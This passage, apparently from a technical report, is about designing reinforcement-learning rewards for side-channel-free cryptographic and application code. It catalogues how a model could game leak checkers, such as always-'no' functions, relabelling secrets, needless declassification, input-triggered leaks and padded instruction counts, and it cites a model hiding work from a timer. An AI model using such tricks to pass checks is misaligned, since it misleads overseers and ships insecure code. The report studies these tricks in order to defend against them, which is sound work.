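| Constant-time, passes | 1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Constant-time, false alarm | 1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Leaks, but passes | 1 | 1 | +1.73 |
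| Leaks, and the checker finds it | 5 | 0 | −0.58 |

Training treats the hidden leak as a success and the good program with the false alarm as a failure.

If such errors are random, they mostly slow training down. If secure code fails with probability *f* and leaking code passes with probability *m*, their average rewards differ by 1 − *f* − *m*. With *f* = 20% and *m* = 10%, the difference is 0.7, compared with 1 if there were no errors, so secure code still gets a clearly higher reward on average.

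Systematic errors are more dangerous. Suppose 20% of a model's programs are secure, 79% leak in ways the checker always finds, and 1% contain a leak it never finds. The checker passes secure programs 80% of the time. As a rough model of training, let each kind's share grow in proportion to its average reward. The obvious leaks disappear after one round. The hidden leaks gain on the secure programs by a factor of 1/0.8 = 1.25 per round, so they go from one for every 20 secure programs to the majority after 14 rounds. Without false alarms, both kinds would always pass and the ratio would stay at 1 to 20. False alarms can therefore turn a rare missed leak into what the model usually writes. Real training changes the shares more gradually, but in the same direction.

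Of the 76 TIMECOP alerts that were checked, 51 were false alarms, but this ratio can't be used for *f* because it is a share of alerts, not of secure programs. For some tasks *f* is close to 1. For example, if a task needs rejection sampling and the scorer allows no declassification, a taint tracker will fail nearly every correct solution.

A lab could estimate such errors before training. Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each scorer preferred the worse of two answers, counting a tie as half an error. The scorer that checked only decisions had an error of 50.4%, no better than chance. For constant-time checks, a lab could pair leaking functions with their repaired versions. Ordinary unit tests would have an error of 50% on these pairs, because both versions pass and therefore tie.

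### The cost of one training step

The following estimates are for a step with 512 candidate programs. The 30-minute limit for symbolic execution and the 210,000 timing measurements come from Adjonyo and colleagues. The use of 64 processor cores and the times for type checking, trace comparison and a single timing measurement are assumptions.

| Check | Time per program | Total for 512 programs | Time on 64 cores |
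|---|---|---|---|
| Type check | 1 s (assumed) | 0.14 core-hours | 8 s |
| One tainted run | 2 s (upper limit from the 2023 benchmark) | 0.28 core-hours | 16 s |
| Trace comparison of a small routine | 10 s (assumed) | 1.4 core-hours | 80 s |
| Timing, 210,000 measurements | 3.5 min (assuming 1 ms each) | 30 core-hours | 28 min |
| Symbolic execution | 30 min | 256 core-hours | 4 h |

The estimates for trace comparison and timing depend heavily on the program. An RSA operation whose traces take 14 minutes to compare, as one did in the 2023 benchmark, would raise the total for trace comparison to about 120 core-hours. A string comparison that runs in a microsecond would need only 0.2 seconds of timing. Timing also needs machines with little other activity. If only eight of the 64 cores could take measurements at once, timing would take 3.7 hours instead of 28 minutes.

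For comparison, a training step in the largest DafnyBench run took about an hour on 32 graphics processors and covered 128 to 256 episodes. Each call to Dafny could last up to 30 seconds, but most calls ran while the model was still writing other programs, so scoring took well under a quarter of the step's time. Type checks, tainted runs and small trace comparisons would fit easily into such a step.

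Symbolic execution would take too long on 64 cores, but it would finish in half an hour on 512. At assumed prices of 5 cents per core-hour and $2 per hour for a graphics processor, the checks would cost about $13 per step, compared with $64 for the graphics processors. A greater problem is that BINSEC/Rel2 didn't finish exploring any of the signature schemes in the NIST study, so even with 30 minutes per program, its passes would be unreliable for code of that size.

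If an agent checks its work on each of 20 turns, all these times grow 20-fold. Tainted runs would still take only about five minutes per step on 64 cores. Tan's first run made about 200,000 verifier calls. That many calls would take 111 core-hours at 2 seconds each, but 100,000 core-hours at 30 minutes each.

A lab could run the fast checks on every program and a slow one on a random sample. The penalty for a leak that the slow check finds must then be large enough to offset the low chance of selection. In the earlier example, hidden leaks always pass the fast check and secure code passes 80% of the time. If a slow check examines 5% of the programs that pass and always finds the leak, a hidden leak receives an average reward of 0.95 − 0.05*P*, where *P* is the penalty. This is less than the 0.8 average for secure code only if *P* is greater than 3. The slow check must also raise almost no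 false alarms, because each one would give a secure program the same heavy penalty.

### Passing without being secure

A function that always answers "no" leaks nothing about a password. If a scorer used the weighted average from the SQL experiment with α = ½, and nine out of ten unit tests expected "no", this function would score 0.95, while a correct comparison that stops early would score 0.5. To prevent this, the scorer can give credit for security only when a program passes every functional test. Those tests should include equal strings, because two random 16-byte strings are almost never equal and a function that always answers "no" would pass random tests. They should also include strings that differ in just one byte, for each of the 16 positions, to catch functions that skip some bytes.

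The model might also relabel the secret as public, so the task should fix the labels, and the scorer should apply them from a test program that the model can't edit. If every solution has the same interface, as the NIST signature schemes do, a script can generate this test program. The test program should also supply the random numbers and label them as secret, because labels on the inputs don't cover secrets that the tested code generates itself. Two tools in the 2023 benchmark missed known leaks of such secrets. The test program should also reject code that removes labels or behaves differently under the checker, as OpenSSL unintentionally does under Valgrind.

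Declassification is a less obvious way to relabel data, because type checkers and taint trackers accept it without examining it. The simplest countermeasure is to list in the task the values that a program may release and have the scorer reject any other declassification. The scorer can also check the released values. In a password comparison, for example, the only released bit should match the answer from a trusted reference implementation. For secrets that leak through whether a program continues or hangs, *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) describes a procedure that finds the smallest set of declassifications the program needs to pass the type checker. A scorer with a similar procedure for other leaks could reject programs that declassify more than necessary, but it couldn't determine whether the necessary releases were acceptable.

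A program can keep a secret on the tested public inputs and leak it on others, for example by using the early-stopping loop only for guesses that begin with four particular bytes. Hidden random tests won't find this leak, since a random guess triggers it with probability 1 in 2^32, but a type checker will. A scorer that relies on running the program can reject any small function with code that the tests never execute, which is a useful but incomplete check.

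The program may also leak through something the checker doesn't examine. Instruction counts, which Njungle and colleagues compare, would be especially easy to exploit. A model could keep a branch on the secret and add dummy instructions to the shorter path until the counts match. A scorer that compares branches and addresses catches this but can still miss variable-time instructions. It should therefore also examine the compiled binary and allow only approved instructions to operate on secrets.

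Checking the binary doesn't help if the checker first simplifies the program in a way that removes the leak. Arranz-Olmos and colleagues constructed exploitable programs that two popular constant-time analysis tools accept for this reason. During training, a model could find such programs by trial and error. A second checker that works differently would make this harder.

Timing tests would catch some leaks that the other checks miss, but models can learn to cheat them too. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a model trained to write faster code for graphics processors. The benchmark timed only the main queue of work, so the model learned to put work in other queues. The fix was to wait for all the queues to finish before stopping the timer. A timing test for secrets would likewise have to wait for all the program's threads, or forbid extra ones.

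Even with these countermeasures, a model might learn to write constant-time code where nobody needs it. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that in one project, repeated rounds of security improvements produced overengineered code, and that training on this code made models less useful. A constant-time reward should therefore apply only to tasks that involve a secret and set a limit on running time.

### Rewards for attack and for defence

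Rewards for finding leaks avoid many of these problems. If a model submits two secrets and one public input, a scorer can run the program once with each secret, and any difference between the traces proves a violation. For stronger evidence, the scorer can hide a random 16-byte secret and let the model interact with the program. Recovering the secret shows that the leak is exploitable, since a blind guess has a one in 2^128 chance of being right.

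*Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) used a reward of this kind to train Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which the solver has to recover a hidden piece of text. The model's success rate rose from 10% to 30% over 251 training steps. At first, it often wrote valid code but made up an answer instead of running the code. A made-up answer almost never matches the hidden text, so this part of the reward was hard to get by cheating.

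An attack reward still requires that the model cannot read the secret from a file or from the scorer's memory. The reward can also be too sparse, because the model earns nothing unless it recovers some of the secret. Unlike the reward for defence, it rarely gives credit for a false success.

A reward for writing code without leaks has to cover every pair of runs, and even for a fixed guess, a 16-byte secret gives about 2^255 pairs of different secrets. A lab could train an attacking model and reward the defender whenever the attacker fails, but this could reward leaky code if the attacker missed the leak, which makes the scorer optimistic in Arunkumar and colleagues' sense. Training will most likely improve a model's ability to find leaks more reliably than its ability to write code without them.

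### Small routines

For small cryptographic routines, type checking and tainted runs remove most of this difference, because a type check covers all inputs and a clean tainted run covers all secrets for one public input.

A tester can extend the coverage of a tainted run by marking more data as secret than the policy requires. In the string comparison, the guess is public, but a good implementation never needs to branch on its contents. If the tester marks both strings as secret but not their length, one clean run covers every combination of secret and guess of that length. The trick with four particular bytes then fails, because the program has to branch on the guess to recognise them. If the task fixes the length at 16 bytes, one clean run of at most two seconds covers all 2^256 combinations. Covering every length from 0 to 64 bytes takes 65 runs, or about 17 minutes for 512 programs on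 64 cores.

This method doesn't work for every routine. ML-KEM uses rejection sampling to expand a public seed into a matrix, so correct code has to branch on values computed from the seed. Marking the seed would cause false alarms, and leaving it unmarked means each run covers only one seed. A type system that distinguishes public from secret data handles this case for all seeds.

The most promising reward for small routines would therefore combine functional tests, a type check of the source code with labels fixed by the task, and tainted runs of the compiled program. The type check covers inputs that the runs don't, and the runs can catch leaks the compiler added. A model could still exploit leaks outside the leakage model, faults in the checkers, and leaks the compiler added that occur only on inputs the runs don't cover.

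A lab can reduce the risk of faults in the checker by keeping it small and proving it correct. *Verifying Type Soundness for Nontransitive Information Flow Security* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof for an information-flow type system. The language definition, type system and proof total 635 lines of Dafny. The language is tiny, though, and a proof for a real one would be much longer.

### Whole applications

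A cryptographic key must stay secret from everyone while the program runs, but in an application, who may see a piece of data depends on the person and can change. A hospital's booking system might let a doctor read a patient's file only after a referral. It also has to reveal some information about other patients, since telling one patient that an appointment is taken shows that someone else has booked it. Someone must decide which of these releases are acceptable before a checker can enforce the rules. The model being trained shouldn't decide, because permitting too much would make its reward easier to earn.

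Having many users is a smaller obstacle. Suppose Alice may send data to Bob, and Bob may send data to Carol, but Alice's data must not reach Carol. Denning's lattice rules out such policies because it requires flows to be transitive. *Verifying Type Soundness for Nontransitive Information Flow Security* shows that a checker can handle them as a series of ordinary two-label problems, one for each security level.

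Applications also use threads, databases and network services, so two runs can differ for reasons unrelated to a secret. Comparing traces would then require many runs and a statistical test. Taint tracking may lose its marks when data is stored in a database and read back. There are far too many possible public inputs to test each one, and few applications have a specification complete enough to check whether the program still works correctly.

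In a second experiment, Ma and colleagues asked a model to fix reported problems in large Python projects. For each problem, the model also had to write a smaller program that described the required behaviour and prove that program correct. The verifier checked the smaller program, while ordinary tests checked the fix, so the proof did not cover the application itself. With the frozen proof model's help, the share of held-out problems that the model fixed rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. Without that help, the share of complete proofs rose from 84.4% to 89.9%, but the improvement in the fixes was too small to distinguish from chance. Similarly, a real booking system could still leak patients' data even if a simplified version were proved to keep each patient's data separate.

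For whole applications, two-run tests therefore work better as penalties than as rewards. In the booking system, for example, the scorer could subtract points if changing one patient's data changes what another user sees in a way the policy doesn't allow.
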